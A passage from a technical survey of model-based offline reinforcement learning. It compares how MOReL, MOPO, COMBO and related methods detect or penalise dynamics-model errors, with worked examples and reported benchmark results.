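Let ε be the share of discounted time that the optimal policy spends on pairs missing from the data. In this example, every offline method loses at least a constant times R_max ε/((1 − γ)² log(1/(1 − γ))). With unlimited data and a perfect planner, MOReL loses at most 2R_max ε/(1 − γ)², so the two bounds match except for a constant and a logarithm. (The published constant of 1/4 is too large, because the optimal policy in the example spends up to ten times the stated ε outside the data. Correcting this doesn't change the form of the bound.)

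The result applies to problems where the recorded data contain no clue to the right action. On other problems, a model may generalise correctly to untried actions, and a method that trusts the model can then do better than one that halts. In the version of the example where leaping works, the trusting method gets 18 and the halting method gets 10.

### The detector in practice

Nobody can guarantee the accuracy of a neural network on unseen inputs, so the practical version of MOReL uses ensemble disagreement. Kidambi and colleagues train four dynamics models with different random starting weights and data orders. They treat a state-action pair (s, a) as unknown if the largest distance between any two of the four predicted next states exceeds a threshold.

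Unlike the estimator in MOPO's code, this measure depends on how much the models disagree. For the two networks whose predictions of a robot's position were 5 metres apart, it gives 5 instead of 0.1. But if all four models make the same mistake, their disagreement is zero and the detector does not flag the error.

The threshold is the average disagreement on the recorded pairs plus β standard deviations. Kidambi and colleagues tune β in steps of 5, from 0 up to the value at which the threshold equals the largest disagreement on any recorded pair. Every recorded pair with above-average disagreement counts as unknown when β is 0, and none do at the top of the range.

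The penalty in the code also differs from the one in the theory. The code ends the rollout and gives a single large negative reward, equal to the lowest reward in the dataset minus 30, 50, 100 or 200. Kidambi and colleagues chose the method's settings by running policies in the real environment, so the method as tested was not strictly offline.

A designer can also calibrate a threshold from the model's behaviour. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) does this for rollouts that train the model. Near the end of a warm-up period, the procedure records the uncertainty at a chosen forecast length, such as four steps, in each of ten training iterations. The threshold is the median of these ten values, averaged over at least three training runs. Later rollouts stop when their uncertainty reaches the threshold. The designer still has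 to choose the forecast length, but a length is easier to interpret than a distance between predicted states.

### Long rollouts and the drift action

The false value of drifting arises only when rollouts are short enough to end at the new state and the training target uses the critic's value for that state. MOReL's planner largely avoids both conditions. Its imagined trajectories run for 400 or 500 steps, and it uses a natural policy gradient, which estimates from whole trajectories how a small change in the policy would affect their total reward.

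An imagined trajectory that drifts therefore continues from the new state and collects the rewards the model predicts there. Drifting is worth 4.5 if those predictions are right. If the four models disagree about what happens next, the trajectory halts and drifting looks far worse. The agent stays in either case. Discounting at 0.99 per step would also shrink any error in a critic's estimate added at the end of a 400-step rollout to less than 2% of its size.

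Sims and colleagues nevertheless list MOReL among the methods that fail when the dynamics model is perfect. As they say, its disagreement measure is then zero, so no rollout is halted. But they trained SAC on short rollouts, so their result doesn't carry over to MOReL's original planner. It does apply when a designer adds MOReL's detector to MBPO and keeps rollouts of one to five steps.

An agent can stop a rollout without penalizing it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) distinguishes termination, after which all rewards are zero, from truncation, after which the agent still counts the critic's estimate of later rewards. Its method truncates rollouts when ensemble disagreement passes a threshold and adds no negative reward. This keeps the agent from training on poor predictions, but the value beyond the cut still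 comes from the critic's estimate, which is the source of the drift error.

Ni and colleagues found that versions of their agent with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values, so they set the halting threshold high enough for rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, discounting reduces an error in the final value to 95% of its size over 5 steps, 53% over 64 and 0.6% over 512. MOReL avoids the problem even when a rollout halts early, because it gives a fixed reward at HALT and doesn't need a critic to estimate the value of what comes next.

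### Does halting prevent exploitation?

Kidambi and colleagues tested halting by running the same planner with and without it on four simulated robots, using data from a partly trained policy. Without halting, the agent improved at first and often matched the best model-free methods, but after a few hundred policy updates its real return fell quickly on the hopper, half-cheetah and walker. With halting, the return rose almost steadily. A designer could avoid the drop without halting by stopping training at the peak, but finding the peak requires trials in the real environment.

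The result fits a later experiment with a different aim. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner that deliberately perturbs a model's predictions to make a trained policy more robust. The perturbations push the model into unfamiliar states. The method worked when it used MOReL's rule for ending rollouts early, but without that rule it performed worse than the original policy.

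Kidambi and colleagues also compared return in the pessimistic MDP with real return during training. The two tracked each other closely, and the pessimistic return never rose far above the real one. This is a demanding test because the planner was searching for policies with high pessimistic returns and could have exploited any large error in the known region. But they had tuned the settings with real trials, so a designer without such trials can't count on the same agreement.

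Halting did not confine the agent to the recorded behaviour. The table gives average raw returns.

| Robot | Partly trained policy | MOReL, data from that policy | MOReL, data from random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,202 | 3,642 | 2,354 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,206 | 6,028 | 2,698 |
| Walker | 1,439 | 3,709 | 1,290 |
| Ant | 1,241 | 3,663 | 1,001 |

On three of the robots, MOReL got more than two and a half times as much reward as the policy that collected its data. It did much worse with data from random actions. We would expect this from the hitting time, since a robot that moves at random rarely reaches the states that a good runner passes through.

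### Hard halting or a soft penalty

A hard threshold is safer than a penalty when uncertainty is moderate. When the estimated chance of a wrong landing was 40%, MOPO's penalty was too small to stop the agent from leaping. A detector that halts imagined trajectories when that chance reaches 20% prevents the leap, but it also rules out a worthwhile shortcut with a 30% risk.

Near the threshold, a tiny change in disagreement changes the value of leaping from 18 to −18. Below the threshold, the agent receives no penalty for uncertainty, so the policy search can exploit whatever errors remain among the known pairs. A soft penalty would apply to each of those pairs. The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal, and the theory doesn't specify how much disagreement corresponds to a given α.

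The size of κ also affects how much risk the agent accepts. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads to the state worth 20 with probability 1 − q, and to a state where every action is unknown and gives no reward with probability q. With κ = 2, the second state is worth −18, and the agent prefers the action to staying only if q is below 23%. Rewards in the example are never negative, so κ = 0 would still be a worst-case assumption, and it would raise the limit to 44%. The standard choice of κ = R_max therefore makes the agent more cautious than necessary here.

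Ni and colleagues showed an extreme case of such caution when they studied soft penalties in a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. The data cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays that machine, even when the other is better. An agent with no penalty but with a memory of its own results tries the other machine and keeps playing whichever pays more. It loses little if the unseen machine is worse, but where one bad trial can break a robot, the agent may not be able to switch back.

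On D4RL, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6. But the two methods also differ in their planner, rollout length and uncertainty measure, so the scores don't show whether hard or soft pessimism is better.

### Penalising inside and truncating outside

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their model assigns a number, called an energy, to each combination of state, action and possible next state. Plausible combinations have low energy. To predict the next state, the program starts from a guess and adjusts it in small, slightly random steps towards lower energy.

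Training contrasts each recorded next state with 20 false ones. False states made with random noise would be too easy to reject, so Fang and colleagues first train a network to compress next states into a short code. They then alter the code of a real next state and decode it, which produces false states that resemble real ones. The model therefore has to learn a sharp boundary around the data.

If the energy is still above a threshold after the search, the rollout ends, and everything beyond that point counts as zero. Below the threshold, the agent uses a soft penalty. Each of five models predicts ten next states, and the agent averages the critic's values for each model's states. The training target is the reward plus the discounted mean of the five averages, minus λ times their standard deviation. The penalty is therefore zero when the models disagree about the next state but the critic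 values all the predicted states equally.

Suppose that four of the five models predict that leaping leads to a state worth 20 and the fifth predicts a state worth 0. The mean is 16 and the standard deviation is 8, so the target is 14.4 − 8λ. With λ = 0.5 the target is 10.4 and the agent leaps, but with λ = 1 it is 6.4 and the agent stays. Fang and colleagues used weights from 0.5 to 2.5, depending on the task.

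Their performance bound has two parts. The first adds up the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path inside the trusted region, and the second is 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the probability that this policy ever leaves it. The disagreement only has to bound the error inside the region, which is a weaker assumption than MOPO's. But the second part does not depend on when the policy leaves. In the example, a departure after 50 steps adds 40 to this bound, compared with 0.2 in MOReL's.

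Treating all rewards after a halt as zero is pessimistic only if the real rewards wouldn't be negative. If every reward in the example were 2 lower, staying would be worth −10, and an agent could improve its imagined return by seeking out an unknown state to end the trajectory. MOReL prevents this by giving a negative reward when a trajectory is halted.

Fang and colleagues removed each form of pessimism in turn on three D4RL datasets from medium-skill policies.

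| Robot | Both | No truncation | No soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

Removing the soft penalty did far more damage on all three. Fang and colleagues explain that truncation leaves some doubtful transitions below the threshold, where the policy can still exploit them. However, their rollouts last at most five steps, which gives the agent little time to move far from the data, and truncation adds no penalty. Truncation may matter more with rollouts of several hundred steps, like MOReL's.

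## How well do uncertainty estimates track the model's real errors?

MOPO and MOReL both rely on an estimate of the model's error, so neither can protect the agent from errors the estimate misses. A designer working with a real robot can't check the estimate outside the recorded data, but researchers using a simulator can put the robot in any state, run an action and compare the resulting state with the model's prediction.

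### Five estimators

Lu and colleagues compared estimators that all use the same ensemble of N networks. Network i predicts a mean next state μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each component of the state.

- The maximum learned variance, which MOPO uses, is maxᵢ ‖σᵢ‖. Despite the name, it is a standard deviation.
- The maximum pairwise difference, which MOReL uses, is the largest gap between two mean predictions, maxᵢⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖.
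- The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of (1/N)Σ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄², where μ̄ is the average of the means. This equals the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means, so it combines the networks' own uncertainty with their disagreement.
- The log-likelihood variance takes a next state s′ sampled from one network, computes log pᵢ(s′) under every network, and measures the variance of the results.
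- The leave-one-out divergence is KL(pᵢ ‖ p₋ᵢ). It compares the distribution of one randomly chosen network with a single Gaussian that summarises the others. KL is the average amount by which the log probability under the first distribution exceeds that under the second.

Suppose again that two networks predict a robot's position, one at 0 metres and the other at 5 metres. The table shows what happens when both networks double their predicted standard deviation. The log-likelihood variance is calculated for a sampled state at 0 metres.

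| Estimator | Both σ = 0.1 | Both σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum learned variance | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | 5 | 5 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 2.50 | 2.51 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 390,625 | 24,414 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 1,250 | 312.5 |

The last two estimators fall steeply when σ rises, because they measure the gap between the networks relative to the predicted variance. The two maxima have a different weakness, since an extra network can raise them but never lower them. A designer who enlarges the ensemble may therefore have to retune the weight λ. Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble standard deviation changed much less with the number of networks.

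### Two tests against real errors

In their first test, Lu and colleagues trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured the models' prediction errors on other datasets, which different policies had collected with the same robot.

The second test used the errors that an agent finds when it exploits a model. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the model without a penalty and kept the five whose imagined returns most exceeded their real ones. They then replayed these policies' imagined steps in the simulator to get the true next states.

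The table gives the rank correlation between each estimator and the squared prediction error. The correlation is 1 if the estimator ranks transitions in exactly the order of their errors, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Estimator | Half-cheetah, other data | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum learned variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
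| Maximum pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first three estimators perform similarly, with the ensemble standard deviation slightly ahead. When a policy exploits the model, which is when accurate estimates matter most, all three get clearly worse on the half-cheetah but not on the hopper.

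Even the second test may overstate how well the estimates track the model's errors, because its policies were trained without a penalty. An agent trained with one has an incentive to seek out transitions where the estimate is too low.

### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs

An uncertainty estimate may be high because the model's prediction is wrong or only because the input is far from the data. To separate these cases, Lu and colleagues marked the imagined steps with the largest prediction errors, and separately those farthest from any recorded state-action pair. They measured the probability that an estimator gives a marked step a higher value than an unmarked one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. With the top 10% of steps marked, the ensemble standard deviation scored 0.90 on prediction error and 0.79 on distance.

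Low estimated uncertainty far from the data is an advantage if the model generalises well, because the agent can use accurate predictions that a penalty on distance would discourage. But Lu and colleagues also mention that the estimate may be low because neural networks can map very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation. Every network in the ensemble may then process an unfamiliar input as if it were a familiar one.

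An estimator can score well on this test and still raise mostly false alarms when large errors are rare. For the top 1% of prediction errors, the ensemble standard deviation scored 0.93, but its average precision was 0.25, meaning that only about a quarter of the steps it flagged had errors that large, averaged over possible thresholds. A rule that stops a trajectory at every flagged step would therefore cut off many accurate trajectories, whereas a soft penalty would only make them somewhat less attractive.

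### Longer rollouts and larger penalties

Because errors tend to come in brief spikes, a long rollout can still be useful if the penalty is large during the spikes. Lu and colleagues searched automatically for better settings on each D4RL dataset. The resulting agents scored 65.2 on average, compared with 34.2 for their own run of MOPO. The selected rollouts were at least 12 steps long on nine of the twelve datasets, while MOPO had used at most 5 steps.

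The evidence for larger penalties is weaker. The best weight was above 5 on six datasets, and close to 40 on two of those, but it was below 1 on three others, even with long rollouts. Weights for different estimators are not directly comparable. Longer rollouts also reduce the error behind "drift" in the four-action example, so better handling of dynamics errors may not explain the whole gain.

The search also showed that two estimators can rank predictions by uncertainty in nearly the same order and still produce very different agents. The ensemble variance, which is the square of the ensemble standard deviation, never led to high scores on the hopper but brought large gains on the half-cheetah. Squaring changes the relative size of the penalties. If a standard deviation of 1 reduces the reward by 1 unit, a standard deviation of 3 reduces it by 3 units without squaring and by 9 with it.

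### The regression in the COMBO paper

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) reached a more negative conclusion in *COMBO*. Their method lowers the critic's values on imagined data without measuring uncertainty, and they wanted to show why one might avoid measuring it. They fitted a straight line to predict the model's true error from the maximum learned variance on halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle, the two tasks that require the agent to go beyond the recorded behaviour. The line predicted the error poorly on both.

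This can be true even if Lu and colleagues' correlations are right. The COMBO test covered one estimator, and in Lu and colleagues' tests that estimator usually had a weaker linear correlation with the error than the pairwise difference or the ensemble standard deviation did. COMBO's tasks were also harder, since the robot has to move in ways its data hardly cover.

The two studies also used different measures of success. Suppose four transitions have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 100, and the estimator assigns them uncertainties of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ranking is perfect, but the best-fitting straight line predicts errors of about 41 for the third transition and 71 for the fourth. Errors that come in spikes are distributed like this, so a straight line can fit badly even when the estimator identifies the worst transitions.

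Yu, Kumar and colleagues suggest that poor uncertainty estimates might be the main reason MOPO did worse than COMBO on these tasks, but their regression doesn't establish this. The same estimator had clearly raised the model-based agent's return on both tasks, and replacing it with the true error had helped only slightly in MOPO's own tests.

### Correct order, wrong size

An uncertainty estimate can rank a model's errors well and still be too small, when used as a penalty, to change the agent's choice. Singh tested a released model of a four-legged robot. The model is an ensemble of five networks, and their disagreement serves as a penalty. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90. But one step ahead, the average error was 8.3 times as large as the disagreement. If the disagreement were a correctly sized standard deviation, about 68% of the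 errors would be smaller than it, but only 16% were.

Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps to reach 68%. Suppose the estimate for leaping in the four-action example is 6.6 times too small, 0.15 instead of 1. The penalty is then 18 × 0.15 = 2.7, so leaping still has an estimated value of 15.3 and the agent leaps. A larger λ would fix this if every estimate were too small by the same factor, but if the factor varies, a λ large enough for the worst transition is too large for the others.

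The shortfall grows between one step and 100 steps partly because the released code feeds the average prediction back to all five networks, so their trajectories can't separate. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. The shortfall at the first step matters more for a penalty on single transitions, which doesn't have to account for accumulated error. Singh trained no policies, so the test doesn't show how much the shortfall harms an agent's performance.

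The networks' own predicted standard deviations were far worse, at less than a thousandth of the error. Singh traced this to the training loss, which squares the error of a random draw from the predicted distribution. For a predicted mean μ, standard deviation σ and true outcome y, the expected loss is (μ − y)² + σ². This is lowest at σ = 0 for any μ, so training pushes σ towards zero. With the usual likelihood loss, the same kind of network recovered a known noise level to within 2% on average. A designer who relies on learned variance should therefore check which loss the code uses.

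An ensemble can also overestimate its error, as Benechehab and colleagues found on hopper data that the models hadn't trained on. They added the networks' own variances to the variance between the networks' means, while Singh measured only the spread between means. A designer can't predict from either result whether a new ensemble will overestimate or underestimate its error.

### When all the networks make the same mistake

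Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share. For N predictions μᵢ of an outcome y,

(1/N)Σ(μᵢ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + (1/N)Σ(μᵢ − μ̄)².

The left-hand side is the networks' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, which the agent can compute. The term before it is the squared error of their average prediction, which the agent can't compute without knowing y. If three networks predict 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 metres and the robot lands at 0, the average squared error is 25.007, and disagreement accounts for only 0.007 of it. A larger λ or a lower halting threshold doesn't help much, because it would also affect other transitions with the same small disagreement, whose predictions may be accurate.

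The networks can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Networks with the same design may extrapolate in the same way. Training each network on a different resample of the data makes them differ, but no resample contains transitions missing from the data. The networks may also be too simple for the dynamics, just as straight lines fitted to different samples from a curve can agree closely and all be wrong. In the model Singh tested, each network shared 89% of its parameters with the others. Using five fully separate networks roughly halved the ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps, but disagreement still understated the error.

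Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) defend disagreement as an indicator of model error in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, explicitly assuming that the model has enough capacity. They stop rollouts when disagreement is high or too much uncertainty has built up. With this method, a small balancing robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real-world experience and clearly outperformed a conventional controller. Unlike an offline agent, though, the robot kept collecting data, so it could correct a confidently wrong prediction by acting on it.

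Models that compress each image into a short code and predict the next code can become less accurate while their uncertainty estimates fall. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied such models on four simulated robot tasks. They chose starting points where five predictors disagreed strongly, ran the policy in the model for 50 steps, and compared the imagined body positions with those in the simulator. The predictors' disagreement soon fell to the level of familiar starting points, while the position error grew. The imagined trajectories seemed to return to familiar codes regardless of what the robot would have done in the simulator. The predicted rewards were also systematically too high.

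The predictors in this experiment could all correctly predict the model's next code, but they couldn't detect that the code no longer matched the robot. This failure probably matters more for a soft penalty than for halting. A soft penalty would apply mainly to the first few steps, after which the agent could collect the inflated rewards, whereas a halting rule that reacted to the first step would end the trajectory there. Berger and colleagues didn't test either remedy.

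### Signals that do not need an ensemble

A designer can also measure how well the data cover a transition. In *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-Based Conservatism*, Kim and Oh (2023) count how often each state-action pair appears in the data, and show that the model's estimation error is inversely proportional to this count. In continuous problems almost no pair occurs twice, so they group pairs by hash code and count the codes instead. If leaping is absent from the data and has its own code, its count is zero even when every network makes the same wrong prediction about it.

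The quality of the count depends on the quality of the grouping. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a newer counting method in small grid worlds, where 10,000 random steps provide exact counts for comparison. The estimated counts matched the exact ones. But grid worlds have few states, and the test does not measure whether the counts predict a model's errors.

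Distance to the data is a similar signal. If the model's error changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error at any point is at most the error at the nearest recorded point plus L times the distance between the two points. With an error of 0.1 at the nearest point, L = 2 and a distance of 0.3, the bound is 0.7. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023) use a smoothed version of this distance in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*. They propose estimating L from how quickly the error changes between recorded points, but the error could change faster elsewhere.

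Comparing every imagined transition with all the recorded data is slow, so Suh and colleagues train a network to estimate the direction towards the data. They add noise to recorded points and train the network to predict how to undo it, a technique called score matching. A planner then adjusts its actions to increase reward while staying near the data. Ensemble disagreement may have low points far from any data, where such a planner can get stuck. The method beat MOPO's published scores on seven of nine D4RL datasets, but it also plans differently, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the uncertainty signal.

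Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their method discourages extrapolation by design. Penalties based on visit counts do the same, so an agent using either would probably avoid unfamiliar actions even if its model had generalised correctly to them.

Benechehab and colleagues instead improved the learned variance of a single model. A standard Gaussian model treats the components of the next state as independent, although they often constrain each other, as the sine and cosine of an angle do. Their autoregressive model predicts the components one at a time, using those already predicted as inputs for the next. On all four hopper datasets, its one-step uncertainty matched its real errors better than the ensemble's did. With this uncertainty as MOPO's penalty, the agent scored 67.0 on the medium data (compared with 14.1 for the ensemble version), 70.6 on the mixed data (29.0), and 64.2 on the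 medium-expert data (32.1). On the random data, the scores were about equal.

These results come from one robot and three runs per dataset. Over ten-step forecasts, the autoregressive model was less well calibrated than the ensemble on three of the four datasets. Benechehab and colleagues argue that one-step accuracy matters more because SAC learns from single transitions. They measured calibration on held-out data from the policies that produced the training data. Far from those data, the model's variance is still an extrapolation, and the model has no second network whose predictions can be compared with its own.

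## Can value estimates be lowered on imagined data without measuring uncertainty?

Yu, Kumar and colleagues designed COMBO (conservative offline model-based policy optimization) so that an agent could be pessimistic without relying on uncertainty estimates. It changes step 3 of the base procedure by adding a term to the critic's loss that lowers the critic's value estimates on imagined state-action pairs and raises them on recorded ones. The agent still trains an ensemble of dynamics models, but uses it only to generate rollouts.

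### Conservative Q-learning

COMBO extends conservative Q-learning (CQL), which has no dynamics model. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced CQL to stop the critic from giving arbitrarily high values to actions missing from the dataset. The simplest version adds a term to the critic's loss, equal to α times the average value of the actions that a policy μ would choose at states in the dataset. Minimizing the loss lowers those values, while the usual squared error term pulls them back toward the Bellman target.

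With a large enough α, every estimate at a recorded state is at or below the true value. But *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, notes that this version tends to underestimate values far too much. CQL therefore also subtracts the average value of the recorded actions. With D for the record, its loss is

α(E[Q(s, a)], s from D and a from μ, − E[Q(s, a)], s and a from D) + ½E[(Q(s, a) − target)²], s and a from D.

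If the critic stores a separate number for each state-action pair, the loss is lowest at Q = target − α(μ(a | s)/π_β(a | s) − 1), where π_β is the data-collecting policy. For example, if π_β picks action A 80% of the time and action B 20%, while μ picks each half the time, A's value rises by 0.375α, B's falls by 1.5α, and the average under μ falls by about 0.56α. Some individual values may be too high. But if μ is the policy under evaluation and α is large enough, the policy's estimated value at each recorded state is still no higher than its true value.

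CQL trains the critic only at recorded states, so the agent gets no training in what to do after an unfamiliar action takes it to an unrecorded state.

### COMBO's critic loss

COMBO adds rollouts and applies the downward pressure to them as well. Its loss is

β(E_ρ[Q(s, a)] − E_d[Q(s, a)]) + ½E_{d_f}[(Q(s, a) − target)²].

Here ρ(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which the current policy visits the state-action pair (s, a) in the learned model, and d(s, a) is the pair's frequency in the recorded data. The critic fits its Bellman targets on a mixture d_f, in which a fraction f of the transitions are recorded and the rest are imagined. The weight β sets the strength of the pessimism.

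The code differs from this in two ways. For most tasks, Yu, Kumar and colleagues applied the downward pressure at both recorded and imagined states. They also used a soft maximum to choose the actions for this term, weighting each action in proportion to exp(Q). If two actions have values of 10 and 18, the second gets 99.97% of the weight, so nearly all the pressure falls on the action the critic rates highest.

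### A charge for novelty

The penalty follows from the loss in two steps. For a single pair, with one stored value Q, the loss contains

β(ρ − d)Q + ½d_f(Q − target)².

Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives β(ρ − d) + d_f(Q − target) = 0, and therefore

Q = target − β(ρ − d)/d_f.

Training lowers the value estimates of state-action pairs that appear more often in the policy's imagined rollouts than in the recorded data, and raises the estimates of pairs that appear less often in the rollouts than in the data.

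For a pair absent from the data, d is 0. If the rollouts follow the current policy, the pair's frequency in the mixture is (1 − f)ρ, so ρ cancels and the penalty is β/(1 − f). The penalty rises from 2β at f = 0.5 to 5β at f = 0.8 because fewer imagined transitions keep the value near its target.

COMBO penalizes novelty regardless of the model's error, so it penalizes an accurate prediction outside the data as much as a false one. In the four-action example, with f = 0.5 and other values held fixed, the estimate for leaping becomes 18 − 2β, so the agent prefers staying only if β exceeds 4.

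| Action | No penalty | β = 1 | β = 5 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leap | 18 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Leap, if the model were right | 18 | 16 | 8 | 18 |
| Press, repeatedly | 20 | 0 | −80 | 0 |
| Drift, with averaged critics | 10.8 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |

COMBO can catch the reward error that MOPO and MOReL miss. The record doesn't include the reward for pressing, so it has no complete transition for that action, and COMBO treats the state-action pair as absent. It subtracts 2β for each press, which adds up to 20β over an endless series. It subtracts 2β only once for leaping, because the agent expects to stay in a well-recorded state afterward. With β = 1, the agent rejects pressing and drifting but still leaps.

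The soft maximum can make the penalty larger. If it selects leaping three times as often as the rollouts do, the penalty is 6β, and β only has to exceed 1.33.

These thresholds are only a guide to a single update, because the value of staying also changes during training. It rises while the policy rarely stays, and falls if the policy stays more often than the data-collecting policy did. In continuous problems, almost no pair occurs twice, and a neural critic gives similar values to similar pairs. Raising the value of a recorded pair therefore also raises the values of similar unrecorded pairs, so the penalty for novelty grows gradually with distance from the data.

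### What the lower bound covers

When rollouts follow the current policy, the average penalty over the policy's imagined visits works out as

βf Σ(ρ − d)²/d_f,

where the sum runs over all pairs. It is positive whenever f is above zero and the two distributions differ. Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough β, the critic's estimate of a policy's return, averaged over the starting states, is no higher than the real return. The proof works because the errors from scarce data and from a wrong model don't grow with β, whereas the penalty does.

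The same algebra shows why the bound holds only on average. Over the recorded pairs, the average penalty is −β(1 − f) Σ(ρ − d)²/d_f, which is negative and therefore a bonus. As Yu, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, the critic can overestimate states that are common in the data but rare in the policy's rollouts. With two equally likely starting states, estimates that are 6 too low in one and 4 too high in the other satisfy the bound, because they are 1 too low on average. CQL's guarantee is stronger here, since it covers each recorded state separately.

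A designer also can't tell from the data whether β is large enough, since that depends on the model's error. Although COMBO's requirement is no easier to check than MOPO's, it is weaker, because β only has to outweigh the total error, while MOPO needs an estimate that covers the error at every state-action pair.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues also derive a condition under which COMBO underestimates values on recorded states less than CQL does. They assume f = 1, where the critic fits no imagined transitions, but their experiments used f = 0.5 or 0.8.

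### What safe improvement means

A second result compares the learned policy with the one that collected the data. With high probability, the learned policy's real return is at least the data-collecting policy's return minus ζ, where ζ has three parts:

- a sampling error, multiplied by f, which shrinks with more data and grows as the learned policy departs from the recorded behaviour
- a model error, multiplied by 1 − f
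- minus βC/(1 − γ), where C is a lower bound on how much larger the learned policy's average penalty is than the data-collecting policy's, per unit of β.

In the example, a model error of 0.01 adds 3.6 to ζ when f = 0.5. The designer can change f to shift weight between the first two parts, relying more on the model when data are scarce and more on the data when the dynamics are hard to learn.

If ζ is negative, the learned policy is sure to be an improvement. Yu, Kumar and colleagues suggest making β large enough to achieve this, but C changes as β grows. The learned policy has the highest penalised return, so its penalty can exceed another policy's only if its unpenalised return, measured in the mixture of data and model used for training, is higher by at least as much. Returns in the example lie between 0 and 20, so βC/(1 − γ) can't exceed 20. C is therefore at most 0.4 when β = 5 and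 at most 0.04 when β = 50. A very large β keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour and can't guarantee ever greater improvement.

### Tasks that the data were not collected for

COMBO might do badly on tasks that require new behaviour if it penalizes every unfamiliar state-action pair. Yu, Kumar and colleagues tested it on the jumping and 30-degree running tasks from the MOPO experiments, and on a third task in which a robot arm must close a door. The arm's data come from two policies for opening the door, one fully trained and one about half as good. The new reward is 1 when the door is fully closed and 0 otherwise. The first two rows give raw returns, and the last gives success rates.

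| Task | Best recorded | CQL | MOReL | MOPO | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah-jump | 1,809 | 741 | 3,229 | 4,017 | 5,309 |
| Ant-angle, 30° | 2,312 | 2,473 | 2,660 | 2,531 | 2,777 |
| Sawyer-door-close | 100% | 36.7% | 42.9% | 65.8% | 98.3% |

COMBO did best on all three tasks, although its lead on the running task was small. The door task required less generalisation beyond the data than it might seem, since 5% of the recorded episodes ended with the door closed and the agent had to recognise and repeat those rare successes.

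Comparing COMBO with MOPO comes fairly close to testing where to put the penalty, because Yu, Kumar and colleagues built COMBO on MOPO's code. However, they also changed the learning rates and selected the settings differently.

A further test shows that performance depends on which states the penalty covers. Yu, Kumar and colleagues added CQL's penalty to MBPO, so that the agent trained on rollouts but lowered the values of unrecorded actions only at recorded states. This version scored 4,053 on jumping, 809 on running at an angle and 62.7% on closing the door, compared with COMBO's 5,393, 2,765 and 100%. On the running task, this version also did worse than CQL, which used no rollouts.

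On the twelve D4RL datasets, COMBO averaged 66.8, slightly more than MOReL and far more than MOPO.

### Choosing β without trials

MOPO and MOReL both rely on trials in the real environment to choose their settings. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, point out that papers often leave such trials undocumented, which makes scores hard to compare. To avoid these trials, Yu, Kumar and colleagues train agents with several values of β from the set {0.5, 1, 5} and compute E_ρ[Q] − E_d[Q] for each. They keep the agent with the lowest result, which is the one whose critic gives imagined pairs the lowest values relative to recorded ones.

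Although a larger β pushes harder on this gap, the rule did not always select the larger value. In a comparison of 0.5 and 5 on nine D4RL datasets, it selected 0.5 on five, and its choice had the higher real score on all nine. On medium walker data, the agent scored 1.9 with β = 0.5 and 81.9 with β = 5, while on mixed walker data it scored 56.0 with β = 0.5 and 27.0 with β = 5. Yu, Kumar and colleagues explain that narrow data need more pessimism than varied data. They also used the rule to choose the rollout policy, the learning rates and f.

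This is good evidence that the rule works on these robots. But the theory doesn't connect the gap to the real return, so a designer with a different kind of problem has little reason besides this record to trust the rule. For the three tasks above, the selected β was 1, which would be too small to prevent the leap in the four-action example. The right β depends on the scale of the rewards, because β is an amount of value.

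### Penalising accurate predictions less

*VIPO* describes CQL as penalising all samples outside the data equally, and COMBO extends this to rollouts. One objection is that the agent should be free to use imagined data that happen to be accurate. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *DOMAIN* that penalising all rollouts equally makes the agent too cautious. Their method keeps COMBO's general form but replaces ρ in the downward term with a distribution ω that gives more weight to state-action pairs where the model seems wrong.

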